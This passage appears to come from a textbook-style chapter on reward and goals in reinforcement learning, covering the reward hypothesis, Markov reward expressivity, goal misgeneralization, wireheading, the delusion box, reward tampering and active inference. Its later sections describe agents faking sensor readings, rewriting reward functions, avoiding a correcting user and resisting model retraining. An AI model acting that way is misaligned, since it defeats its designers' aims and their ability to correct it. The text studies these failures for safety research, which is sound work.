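| Bottom | 0.75 (start) | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The reward also ranks all 1,024 policies, or ways to assign one of four moves to each of the five squares, by their value at the start. The shortest route has a value of 0.75, a zigzag through every square (up, right, down, right, up) has a value of 0.58, and pushing against the bottom wall for ever has a value of 0.

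The discount is also part of the aim. Suppose the bottom right square also ends the run, with a prize of 0.8. At γ = 0.9, this nearer prize is worth 0.69 from the start, less than the further prize at the top right, so the learner still heads for the top right. At γ = 0.5, the nearer prize is worth 0.32 and the further one 0.18, so the learner takes the nearer one.

### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a number the agent receives. According to *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022), the hypothesis matters because, if it is true, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI. This assumes the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence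 as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals.

Every reward gives an ordering of policies, but the hypothesis needs the converse. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must find a Markov reward that conveys it to a learner, Bob. They consider three kinds of task:

- a set of acceptable policies, which should all have the same value at the start, higher than that of any other policy;
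- an ordering of policies, possibly with gaps, which their values should match;
- an ordering of trajectories (sequences of states and actions of a fixed length), which their discounted sums of reward should match.

"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" proves that there are tasks of each kind that no Markov reward can express. For example, Alice may want Bob to pick any one direction in a grid and always move that way.

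A smaller case shows why. A learner alternates between two rooms, whatever it does, and in each room it presses a red or a blue button. Alice accepts "red in both rooms" and "blue in both rooms", but neither of the mixed policies, which press red in one room and blue in the other. (Abel and colleagues use the reverse case, in which only the mixed policies are acceptable.) Suppose some Markov reward makes both of the policies Alice accepts optimal.

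1. The all-red policy visits both rooms. If blue were better than red in either room, the learner could gain by pressing blue there, and all-red would not be optimal. So red is a best action in both rooms.
2. By the same argument, since all-blue is optimal, blue is a best action in both rooms.
3. A policy that takes a best action in every state is optimal. Each mixed policy does this, so both mixed policies are optimal too.

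No Markov reward can therefore make the two uniform policies, and only those, optimal.

Even if Alice allows one uniform policy to beat the other, no reward makes both uniform policies beat both mixed ones. At γ = 0.9, the reward for the button pressed in the first room is multiplied by 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 5.26 in a policy's value, and the reward for the one pressed in the second room by 4.74. The values of the two uniform policies add up to the same total as those of the two mixed policies, because each sum contains all four rewards with the same weights. The totals would differ if both uniform policies beat both mixed ones. The same argument rules out the corresponding ordering of two-step trajectories.

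How much this matters depends on what counts as a task. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that if a task is a single policy with a fixed action for each state, some Markov reward always makes that policy optimal. Alice can reward whatever the policy does, much as we could assign utility 1 to every twitch of Grace's twitching creature. Skalse and Abate still prefer to define a task as an ordering of all policies. A learner in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to correctly rank the imperfect ones the learner might settle on.

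### An algorithm that finds a reward or reports that none exists

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm for each kind of task. The one for policies first calculates how often each policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards weighted by these numbers, so each of Alice's requirements becomes a linear equation or inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming finds the rewards that separate good policies from bad ones by the largest margin ε. The algorithm returns these rewards if ε is positive and otherwise reports that no suitable rewards exist.

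In the two rooms, the value of each uniform policy must be at least ε higher than that of each mixed one, so the combined value of the uniform policies must be at least 2ε higher than that of the mixed ones. But the two totals are equal, so ε can't be positive.

Given a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm checks only the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state, which Abel and colleagues call the fringe. This is enough because a learner can make any policy optimal through a series of improvements that each change one state. An unacceptable policy has to pass through the fringe before it becomes acceptable, so if the acceptable policies beat the fringe, they also beat every other unacceptable policy. The running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem, as long as rewards can be any number. If Alice may use only a few fixed reward values,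 the problem becomes NP-hard, which means that no fast general method is known.

Abel and colleagues estimated how common inexpressible tasks are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of the sets could not be expressed by any reward, and the share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also tested a designed reward on a well-known four-by-three grid with a goal, a fire and a 0.35 chance of slipping sideways. Alice accepted only two very cautious policies, which never step towards the goal beside the fire and rely on slips to get past it. With the designed reward, the learner quickly found one of the two. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour.

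Reward is also tied to the world-model, because a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, even when the environments share the same states and actions. Alice may therefore need to know which environment Bob is in before she can choose a reward that expresses what she wants.

### Adding memory to the state

The usual fix is to include some of the past in the state. Suppose the state in the two rooms includes the last button pressed, and the learner gets a reward of 1 whenever it presses the same colour again. Both uniform policies now earn 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, and both mixed policies earn 0. The reward depends only on the present state and action, so it is Markov again. The learner also gains policies it didn't have before, such as pressing red once and then blue for ever, which earns 8.1.

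A common way to do this is with a reward machine, which *RM-VLM* (2026) defines as a finite set of memory states with rules for moving between them and a reward for each move. The rules depend on simple facts about the environment, such as whether a door is open. The learner chooses its action based on both the environment state and the memory state. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) confirms that reward machines can express a two-state ordering that Markov rewards cannot. Linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens "eventually" or "always", can also express this ordering, but it cannot express some orderings that Markov rewards can.

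Memory makes the learner's problem larger. Remembering just the last move in the six-square grid raises the number of states before the goal from 5 to as many as 21, and there are over a million possible sequences of ten moves. Reward machines keep this down by storing only what the task needs, but they have limits of their own:

- *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) points out that someone has to supply a function that translates raw states into the facts the machine uses, and proposes a version that reads the states directly.
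- *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) notes that ordinary reward machines can't count without a fixed limit.
- *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends them to noisy rewards, such as the varying price of ore that a miner brings to market.

### The axioms behind a Markov reward

Bowling and colleagues start from outcomes instead of policies. They define an aim as a preference ordering over probability distributions of histories, as does *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025). The agent prefers one policy to another if, beyond some length of history, it always prefers the distribution that the first policy produces. Under this definition, some of Abel's counterexamples no longer count. If the learner never visits the second room, no reward can favour one plan for that room over another, but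 the agent can't prefer one either, because both plans produce the same histories.

If the ordering satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, every history has a utility. We could then define a reward as the change in utility at each step, but calculating it might require a complete record of the past. For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Let *t* be a single step, and let *t*·*A* be the future *A* with that step placed in front of it. In terms of utilities, the axiom requires that for any futures *A* and *B*

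$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,[u(A)-u(B)],$$

where γ(*t*) lies between 0 and 1 and may depend on the step but not on the futures. They state it as indifference between two gambles, so that it concerns preferences alone. When γ(*t*) is 1, for example, suppose a coin decides whether the agent gets a wonderful day or a dull one, and one of the two days comes with an hour's wait beforehand. The agent must not care which day the wait is attached to.

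They prove that an ordering satisfies all five axioms exactly when its utility has the form *u*(*t*·*h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*)*u*(*h*), with a utility of 0 for the empty history. Applying this formula step by step gives the familiar discounted sum of rewards. The reward is unique except for its scale. Unlike a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, it has a fixed zero point, because adding a constant to every reward can change the ordering. If we add 1 to every reward in the grid, wandering for ever earns 10 and the learner avoids the goal.

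Alice's preferences in the two rooms violate the fifth axiom, which lets an earlier step change how much a later difference matters but not reverse the preference. After red in the first room, she prefers red in the second, so the formula requires "red in the second room" to have a higher utility than "blue in the second room". After blue in the first room, she prefers blue in the second, so the formula requires "red in the second room" to have the lower utility.

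Wanting two buttons to match is not irrational, so the fifth axiom is an odd requirement of rationality. It works better as a test of whether the model describes each step in enough detail. Once a step includes whether the button matched the last one, Alice's preference satisfies the axiom. Savage similarly added detail when he replaced "a bathing suit" with "a refreshing swim with friends".

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares reward to the form of a sentence and the preference ordering to its meaning. Two rewards therefore mean the same thing if they order policies in the same way. This idea is useful in reward shaping, where a designer adds small rewards to guide a learner towards a distant goal. Suppose moves in the grid never fail, and the designer adds 0.5 for every move towards the goal. Going straight there earns 2.17, but stepping forwards and back for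 ever earns 2.63, so the learner never arrives. The computer scientist Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 how to avoid this. The designer gives each square a number, its potential, and adds γ times the potential of the new square minus the potential of the old one. Moving back then takes away what moving forward added, and the best policy stays the same.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that Bowling and colleagues settled the reward hypothesis on its own terms, but questions how well the hypothesis describes living things. An organism's ultimate goal spans generations, while its goals of keeping its temperature or acidity steady apply within one lifetime.

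### Must the discount be fixed?

The theorem lets the discount vary from step to step, whereas most reinforcement learning uses a single number. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) gives an example that no fixed discount fits. An agent walks forever along a cliff on one of three parallel paths, and can jump down a level but not climb back up. Its designer assigns a utility of 100 to staying on the low path, 0 to the middle one and 50 to the high one, and also assigns utilities to four routes with jumps. With a fixed discount of γ = 0.9, the rewards that fit the high path and the four routes make the low path worth −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order. The same reversal occurs at every fixed γ below 1.

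Pitis argues that these utilities are perfectly rational. Besides the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, he requires that the agent is indifferent between policies that produce the same course of events, that it ranks its plans the same way just before and just after an action, and that what happens after *n* steps matters less and less as *n* grows. From these he derives

$$U(s,a\Pi)=R(s,a)+\Gamma(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}\,[U(s',\Pi)],$$

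the utility of taking action *a* in state *s* and then following the policy Π. The discount Γ can differ between states and actions. It can even exceed 1 at some steps, provided that discounting wins out in the long run, while Bowling and colleagues cap it at 1. *AdaGamma* (2026), which cites Pitis, presents a training method with a discount that depends on the state.

A designer could still keep a fixed discount. Pitis proves that for any such agent with a best policy, there is an ordinary MDP in which the same policy is best and has the right value. But this MDP may rank the other policies wrongly, as in the cliff example. A learner that never finds the best policy could then choose the worse of two alternatives. The same worry led Skalse and Abate to define tasks as orderings.

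### Several objectives and attitudes to risk

Critics of the hypothesis often doubt that one number can combine aims as different as a taxi's safety, punctuality and energy use. Skalse and Abate prove that if a single Markov reward ranks policies in the same order as a rule combining several objectives, then a weighted sum of the separate rewards does too. A single Markov reward therefore cannot express most other ways of combining objectives, such as maximising whichever one is doing worst, or giving safety absolute priority and using punctuality only to break ties.

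Bowling and colleagues reply that such aims violate the axioms. Their example is an aim with a constraint. Suppose a delivery robot must maximise its earnings while keeping its average energy balance at zero or above. A fast round earns 10 and loses one unit of energy, a slow round earns 4 and gains one, and a rest earns nothing and gains one. The robot prefers the slow round because the fast one breaks the constraint. If each round instead has an even chance of being replaced by a rest, the fast option earns 5 on average and just meets the constraint, while the slow option earns 2, so the robot's preference reverses, which the independence axiom forbids. Giving safety absolute priority over punctuality violates the continuity axiom instead, because no chance of greater punctuality, however large, makes up for any loss of safety.

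Whether this saves the hypothesis depends on whether we accept the axioms as conditions on any reasonable aim. Engineers often set constraints, and we can understand them without assuming a hidden exchange rate. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) gives axioms for aims with strict priorities. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several Markov rewards together can pick out any set of policies with a fixed action in each state. In the two rooms, we could give a reward of 0.9 for red in the first room and −1 for red in the second. At γ = 0.9, the total is 0 for both uniform policies, and 4.74 and −4.74 for the mixed ones. If Alice uses this reward together with its negative and requires that neither total fall below zero, only the uniform policies pass.

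Attitudes to risk can also be impossible to express with a Markov reward. Suppose a learner collects either 0 or 100 by chance, and then chooses between 5 for certain and an even chance of 11 or nothing. If its utility is the square root of its total, it should take the certain 5 after collecting 0 (2.24 against 1.66), but gamble after collecting 100 (10.27 against 10.25). These preferences satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but the best choice depends on what the learner has already collected. Skalse and Abate prove that when γ is at least 0.5, no Markov reward can produce totals that equal a curved function of the original totals, such as their square root, across all possible trajectories. An exception is an environment shaped like a tree, where only one path leads to each state, so the state identifies everything that happened before it.

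Memory therefore fixes the problem with risk but not those with constraints or strict priorities. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adds a "stock", a running record of reward so far, to the state. According to Abel and Ho, this allows aims such as keeping the total within a given range.

Skalse and Abate also describe aims that concern what the learner could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". In any one grid, the designer can list the squares with no way back and penalise entering them. That list is wrong for a grid with a one-way door somewhere else, and no single ordinary reward works in every environment. Such an aim refers to the transition probabilities, so an agent can't evaluate it without a world-model.

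### What the trained agent aims at

All these results concern the aims a designer can express, which may differ from what the learner ends up aiming at. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left and must dodge enemies and obstacles. The only reward was 10 points for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right during training. When the researchers then placed the coin at random, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

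The reward was correct, and the agent had not tampered with it. But in every training level, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, so the reward did not favour either aim. The observer in the left-or-right case faced a similar ambiguity when trying to infer an aim from behaviour. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but acts as if pursuing a different reward.

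An agent that runs right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so the raw success rate can mislead. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The difference may only reflect skill at avoiding lava and monsters. Langosco and colleagues also considered whether their agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level, but further tests better supported "go right". The part of the network that estimated value also failed to track the coin. It had learned to rely on location, a different substitute from the one learned by the part that chose actions.

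Other games gave similar results. An agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. A third was trained where keys were scarce and rewarded only for opening chests. When it later had plenty of keys available, it often collected all of them before opening the remaining chests.

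More varied training helps a lot. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun by placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But both fixes require the designer to know which features the agent might confuse. The method in *CoinRun* lets the agent keep learning from the new levels without reward, and its agent turns back for coins it has missed. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) concentrates training on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. When its agents missed the cheese, they often still reached the corner, so they had kept their skills but learned the wrong aim.

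Predicting the aim in advance is harder. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents to seek one object, or first one and then another, and tests which they prefer in new settings. It models these preferences with a few hidden variables that change during training, an idea from theories of how animals learn associations. It then compares the model's predictions with what the agents do. The setting is deliberately simple. Levine says AI safety still needs a theory that could predict an agent's effective utility function from its training.

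## An agent that can fool its sensors and what its aim is about

The CoinRun agent ran past the coin because the coin was always at the end of the level in training. An agent that knows exactly where everything is can also miss its designer's purpose, if its aim is about its sensor readings and it can control them.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) gave this problem its standard form. It describes a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step the agent sends the box a small program, which can change the next observation before it reaches the agent. Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealised agents, all with unlimited computing power, would use the box.

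A reinforcement-learning agent would use a box that lets it change what it observes. Its reward is part of what it observes, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 forever. It does this once its probability that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − *r*), where *r* is the average reward it expects without the box. If *r* is 0.5, the threshold is two-thirds.

A goal-seeking agent gets utility when its observations first meet a condition, and the utility halves with each step of delay. It uses the box to produce the shortest sequence of observations that meets the condition. If faking the observations takes one step and meeting the condition without the box takes four, a one-in-eight probability that the box exists is enough for the agent to try faking. A prediction-seeking agent gets utility for correctly predicting its next observation, so it programs the box to produce observations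 that are easy to predict.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent mostly leaves the box alone. It gains utility by ruling out ways the world could be, and it can't learn anything about the world behind the box from a sequence it wrote itself.

The reinforcement-learning agent needs to change only its reward and can leave its other observations intact. This matters if the environment can damage the agent's code. Ring and Orseau argue that once its reward is fixed at the maximum, this agent behaves like one whose only aim is to survive. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite their observations, so they can no longer see danger.

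### A lamp and a picture of a lamp

Suppose a designer wants a robot to make a broken lamp light up. The robot can try to repair the lamp, which succeeds with probability 0.8. It can also tape a picture of a lit lamp in front of its camera, so the camera image always shows a lit lamp but the lamp stays dark.

| The robot gets a utility of 1 if | Repair | Picture | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| it sees a lit lamp | 0.8 | 1 | picture |
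| the lamp is lit, according to its model | 0.8 | 0 | repair |

Both robots have the same world-model and predict that the lamp behind the picture will stay dark. Teaching the first robot more about lamps therefore won't stop it from faking. The second robot repairs the lamp because it scores each plan by the state its model predicts, and it uses the camera only as evidence about that state.

### Hibbard's model-based utility functions

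It is easy to define utility on the states of a model that the designer wrote. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a way to do it when the agent has to learn the model for itself:

1. The agent looks for the program that best explains its history *h* of actions and observations. A program *q* that is |*q*| bits long has a prior probability of 2<sup>−|*q*|</sup>, so shorter programs start ahead. The agent keeps the program for which *P*(*h* | *q*) × 2<sup>−|*q*|</sup> is highest.
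2. The designer has supplied a specification of what the aim is about, such as a description or photographs of the lamp. An algorithm matches it to a variable in the learned model.
3. The model may have passed through many different sequences of hidden states, given the same history. The agent works out the probability of each such internal history *z*.
4. It multiplies the utility of each internal history by its probability and adds up the results:

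$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z).$$

5. It chooses the action with the highest expected utility over the future, counting later utilities for less.

Suppose the robot has just attempted a repair and hasn't looked yet. The lamp is lit in internal histories with a total probability of 0.8 and dark in the rest, so the utility of the robot's history is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

The robot first has to discover that there is a lamp behind the picture. Suppose that before the lamp broke it went on and off unpredictably, and that the robot sometimes covered its camera and uncovered it a moment later. Each time, the view returned to what it had been. One model stores the lamp's state separately from the view, so it predicts every return. Another stores only the view, which makes it six bits shorter, but it gives each return an even chance. After ten returns, the evidence favours the longer model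 by a factor of 2¹⁰ and the prior favours the shorter one by 2⁶, so the longer model is 16 times as probable. Hibbard's own examples rely on the same kind of inference, that if a pattern of observations resumes where it left off after an interruption, something unseen must have kept its state in the meantime.

In one of those examples, a variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. The agent scores 1 each time it correctly predicts the next value, and it can overwrite the sensor that shows the variable. If it leaves the sensor alone, it predicts three steps in four with certainty and guesses the fourth, for an average score of 0.875. If it overwrites the sensor, it can only guess, and its average falls to 0.5.

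This agent avoids faking for a different reason from the lamp robot. It needs information that the fake would hide, whereas the robot refuses the picture because a picture doesn't light a lamp. Hibbard points out that his argument, which depends on this need for information, applies only if the world contains some chance. In a fully predictable world, an agent with a perfect model has nothing left to learn and no reason to keep its sensors clear, but the lamp robot would still do the repair. Hibbard offers his examples as a demonstration, not as proof that agents of this kind never fool themselves.

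### When the specification or the model is wrong

Hibbard assumes that an algorithm for the second step exists but does not describe one. In his other example the specification is "the variable that is not observed", which fails if the learned model has two such variables or none. An aim such as keeping John Smith healthy requires the algorithm to find both a man and his health in a model that no designer has seen. Photographs of a lit lamp might match the picture better than they match the lamp. If nothing matches, the agent may fail, or it may keep exploring until something does. Hibbard thinks designers know enough about the physical world to write specifications that work in it, but this is a hope, since nobody had yet built the algorithms.

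The first step, keeping only the most probable model, simplifies the calculation but can also change the robot's choice. If the robot had covered its camera only five times, the shorter model would be twice as probable as the longer one. The shorter model doesn't distinguish the lamp from the view, so "the lamp is lit" would refer to the view, the picture would be worth 1, and the robot would use the picture instead of doing the repair. An agent that averaged over both models would value the picture at two-thirds and the repair at 0.8, so it would still do the repair.

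In the short note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) accepted that his method needs an accurate model, but replied that inaccurate models cause simpler disasters anyway. For example, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while drying his hair. However, most mistakes about objects soon produce surprises that help to correct them, whereas a robot that mistakes the picture for the lamp sees exactly what it expects for as long as the picture stays up.

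Finding the most probable model is also hard. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard proves that a search for it can always finish. A program that lists the observations would reproduce the history, and any program longer than that list has too low a prior to be the most probable, so only finitely many candidates remain. But their number doubles with each extra bit of program length, so a real agent has to use an approximation.

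### Four things an aim can be about

The lamp example compares two of the kinds of things an ordering can rank. A Cartesian world model draws a boundary around the agent and distinguishes four kinds: external states outside the boundary, internal states inside it, observations coming in, and actions going out. An aim can also combine several of these.

| What the aim concerns | Aim of the lamp robot | What the robot may do |
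|---|---|---|
| Actions | to perform the steps of a repair | perform them even if the lamp is beyond repair |
| Observations | to see a lit lamp | put up the picture |
| External states | for the lamp to be lit | repair the lamp |
| Internal states | to have a memory of a lit lamp | edit its own memory |

People often call the behaviour of both the second and fourth robots "wireheading", a term that refers to experiments in the 1950s in which rats neglected food to press a bar that stimulated their brains. But the two robots' aims can lead them to act differently. A robot that cares only about its observations has no reason to edit its memory unless doing so would help it see a lit lamp.

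Behaviour often doesn't reveal which kind of aim an agent has. A robot that has never thought of covering its camera will repair the lamp whether it cares about the lamp or about what its camera shows. Even an agent that refuses to fake its observations may not care about the external world. A woman who turns down a perfect virtual reality may want a real life, or she may care only about her observations and strongly dislike the sight of herself putting on the headset. The first explanation is simpler, which is a reason to prefer it, but her choice fits both. The boundary between the agent and the external world is also a simplification. The robot can interfere with its camera and memory because they are physical parts of the same world as the lamp.

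### Reward tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways for an agent to get more reward without doing its task. The agent can tamper with the information that reaches the reward function, as the robot does with its picture. Or it can tamper with the reward function itself, for instance by rewriting the program that calculates the reward.

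Tampering is hard to define when the agent puts a picture in front of the camera. The camera still shows whatever is in front of it, so its relation to the world as a whole hasn't changed, but the relation between the image and the lamp has. Everitt and colleagues therefore define this kind of tampering by the features that matter for the task, so nobody can identify it without knowing the task.

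To find out whether an agent has a reason to tamper, researchers draw a causal diagram with arrows running from its actions to its reward. The agent may gain by changing its reward program if a path from action to reward passes through that program, and can't gain otherwise.

Their main example is a grid containing rocks and diamonds. The designer wants diamonds in the goal area, but the reward function wrongly pays for rocks at first. A user in the grid corrects it if the agent walks past. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the reward for rocks and for diamonds between −1 and +1. Different designs lead to different behaviour:

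| How the agent evaluates its plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| By whatever reward it will actually receive | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| By its present reward function, allowing for how a change would affect its later choices | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By its present reward function, as if that function would never change | Doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds after the correction |
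| By its best estimate of the reward the designer intended | Goes to the user as soon as possible and collects diamonds |

The agent that avoids the user is protecting a mistaken aim, but the same design would also protect a correct aim from accidents. Hibbard had proved a similar result in his 2012 paper, that an agent which judges every change to itself by its present utility function won't adopt a different one. He later used the idea for an AI that scores outcomes by asking simulated people to rate them. If the AI used people's future values, it could raise its score by changing those people, so he has it use the values they held at the start.

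Everitt and colleagues give two remedies for tampering with the reward function's information. The first is a reward function that takes the whole history as input and rewards the agent only while it follows one particular policy. This works if some fixed policy reliably does the task, but programming that policy directly would usually be easier.

The second is a version of Hibbard's idea that bases reward on the agent's beliefs. Everitt and colleagues show that it works only if the reward function reads those beliefs correctly. Suppose the robot's model represents 90 per cent confidence that the lamp is lit as the pair (0.9, 0.1). After further training, it might represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still rewards a high first number would then favour a dark lamp. An agent that foresees this may resist having its model retrained, even if the new model would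 be more accurate. The robot's observations must also sometimes reveal whether the lamp is lit, or training would not make its beliefs track the lamp.

If the robot and its reward function share a camera, the robot has some reason to keep the view clear, because it needs to see. If the reward function has its own camera, the robot can cover it without blocking its own view.

### Desires attached to learned concepts

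In Hibbard's approach, the designer writes a specification and hopes it matches something in the learned model. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, describes in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* how an agent could acquire aims about the contents of its model without any specification. He thinks human brains work roughly this way.

The agent learns a world-model and a record of how desirable each thing in the model is. It can't evaluate the reward function on imagined cases, so it learns about rewards only by receiving them. When a reward differs from what the agent predicted, a simple rule changes the desirability of whatever the agent was thinking about at the time. Byrnes compares the rule to a little demon that edits the agent's desires without understanding them. When the agent plans, it pursues the things it has come to desire, which may or may not include the reward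 signal.

Byrnes therefore distinguishes a weak drive to wirehead, in which the agent wants more reward, other things being equal, from a strong one, in which it wants nothing else. He expects the weak kind, because unexpected rewards also make the agent desire food, friends and whatever else it may be thinking about when they arrive. The order of learning also matters, an effect he calls "Finders Keepers". A child who learns that eating candy predicts a certain reward may later learn that certain signals in the brain predict it too. But because candy already predicts the reward, no prediction error remains to make the signals desirable.

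A lamp robot built this way would first learn to desire a lit lamp. Just finding out that a picture also triggers the reward would not make the picture attractive, but trying it could. If the robot puts up the picture while it knows the lamp is dark, it predicts no reward but receives a reward of 1, and the rule may then make pictures desirable. So "Finders Keepers" protects the original aim better against new knowledge than against experiments.

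The rule can also leave the agent with conflicting desires. The agent may find a plan attractive when thinking about it one way and unattractive when thinking about it another way, because the rule has edited different parts of the model at different times. Such an agent may have no single preference ordering.

### Active inference

Active inference represents both beliefs and aims as probability distributions, and an aim is a distribution over observations. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) describes an agent that perceives by minimising variational free energy and acts by minimising expected free energy.

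Both quantities rest on surprise. If an agent gives an event probability *p*, its surprise at the event is −log *p*, which is zero for a certainty and grows as the event becomes less probable. In the notation that Levine uses, the variational free energy of a belief *q* about the hidden state *z*, after an observation *x*, is

$$F(q,x)=\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big)-\log p(x), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,s)=\sum_z r(z)\log\frac{r(z)}{s(z)}.$$

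The KL divergence measures how far the belief is from the one Bayes's rule gives, and it is zero when the two agree. For the commuter who sees people at the bus stop, the surprise is −log 0.5 = 0.69, using natural logarithms. If she kept her old belief of 0.5 that the bus is coming, *F* would be 0.92. It falls to its minimum of 0.69 when she raises her belief to 0.8. Real agents often can't compute the exact answer, so they choose the best belief from a simpler set.

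To choose a policy π, the agent uses a goal distribution *g* over observations and minimises

$$\mathcal F(\pi)=\sum_t \mathbb E\,[-\log g(x_t)]-\sum_t I_\pi(z_t;x_t).$$

The first term is how surprising the agent's future observations would be, on average, if *g* were its prediction. The second is how much information the agent expects those observations to give about the hidden state.

If we set *u* = log *g*, minimising the first term alone is the same as maximising expected utility. We can also go the other way, because adding a suitable constant to any bounded utility function on observations makes it the logarithm of a probability distribution. For example, utilities of 0 and 1 for two observations become goal probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73.

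Suppose a woman is deciding whether to wear a coat and thinks mild and cold weather are equally likely. Without a coat, she will feel warm in mild weather and cold in cold weather. With a coat, she will certainly feel warm in mild weather and will have a 90% chance of feeling warm in cold weather. The table shows her choice under two goal distributions.

| Goal probability of feeling warm, cold | Act | Expected surprise | Information about the weather | Expected free energy |
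|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | Coat | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | No coat | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | Coat | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | No coat | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.09 |

She wears the coat if she strongly prefers warmth. If her preference is weaker, she goes without the coat so she can learn the weather by feeling the air.

An ordinary expected-utility maximiser would wear the coat in both cases. With only two observations, both goal distributions give the same utility function apart from its zero and scale, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not fix. In active inference the scale matters because it determines how much warmth the woman would give up for a unit of information. She also values information even when she has no use for it. Levine calls valuing information this way a less computationally demanding substitute for planning, since an agent that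 planned exactly would value information only for what it could do with it later.

As an agent's preferences become sharper, gaining information has less influence on its choices. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) proves that in the limit of infinitely sharp preferences, with exact inference and known transition probabilities, the standard active inference scheme maximises reward one step ahead but no further. A recursive version, called sophisticated inference, maximises reward over any finite number of steps.

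### The dark room

An agent that only wanted to avoid surprise would seem to do best in a dark, silent room. If it predicts darkness with certainty, its expected surprise there is zero, compared with 0.69 nats on a street with two equally probable views. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a book review, quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's version of this objection: "There's more to life than that."

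The usual answer is that surprise depends on the agent's model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* argues that evolution and experience give animals prior beliefs, such as an aversion to dehydration, and that most animals would find being shut in a dark room very surprising. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might not. Suppose the goal distribution assigns a probability of 0.05 to darkness and 0.475 to each view of the street. The dark room then scores 3.00 and the street 0.74, and the information gained on the street lowers its score further.

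This answers the objection, but only by adding a distribution that describes what the creature wants. A person and a bat could both minimise surprise while seeking opposite conditions, so the principle alone doesn't determine an agent's aims. An agent that judges its future by *g* and predicts it with a separate model has both a preference and a belief, like Savage's cook.

Researchers disagree about how separate an agent's preferences should be from its predictive model. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) says that a designer has to specify the preference distribution in advance, because these agents generally can't learn what they should do. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) holds that a preference distribution specified independently of the predictive model is "not a deep feature of active inference". The notation also makes preferences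 and predictions harder to tell apart. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) points out that papers may write both the observations an agent predicts and those it prefers as *P*(*o*), though the two usually differ. It also says that the field has no agreed basic definition of expected free energy.

### Goals over observations or hidden states

The goal distribution in Levine's formula covers observations, so an agent that uses it can choose the picture of the lamp over the repair. Suppose *g* assigns 0.99 to seeing a lit lamp and 0.01 to seeing a dark one. The picture then has an expected free energy of 0.01. The repair has an expected surprise of 0.93, minus 0.50 for the information it gives about whether it worked, so its expected free energy is 0.43. The robot puts up the picture because that has the lower expected free energy.

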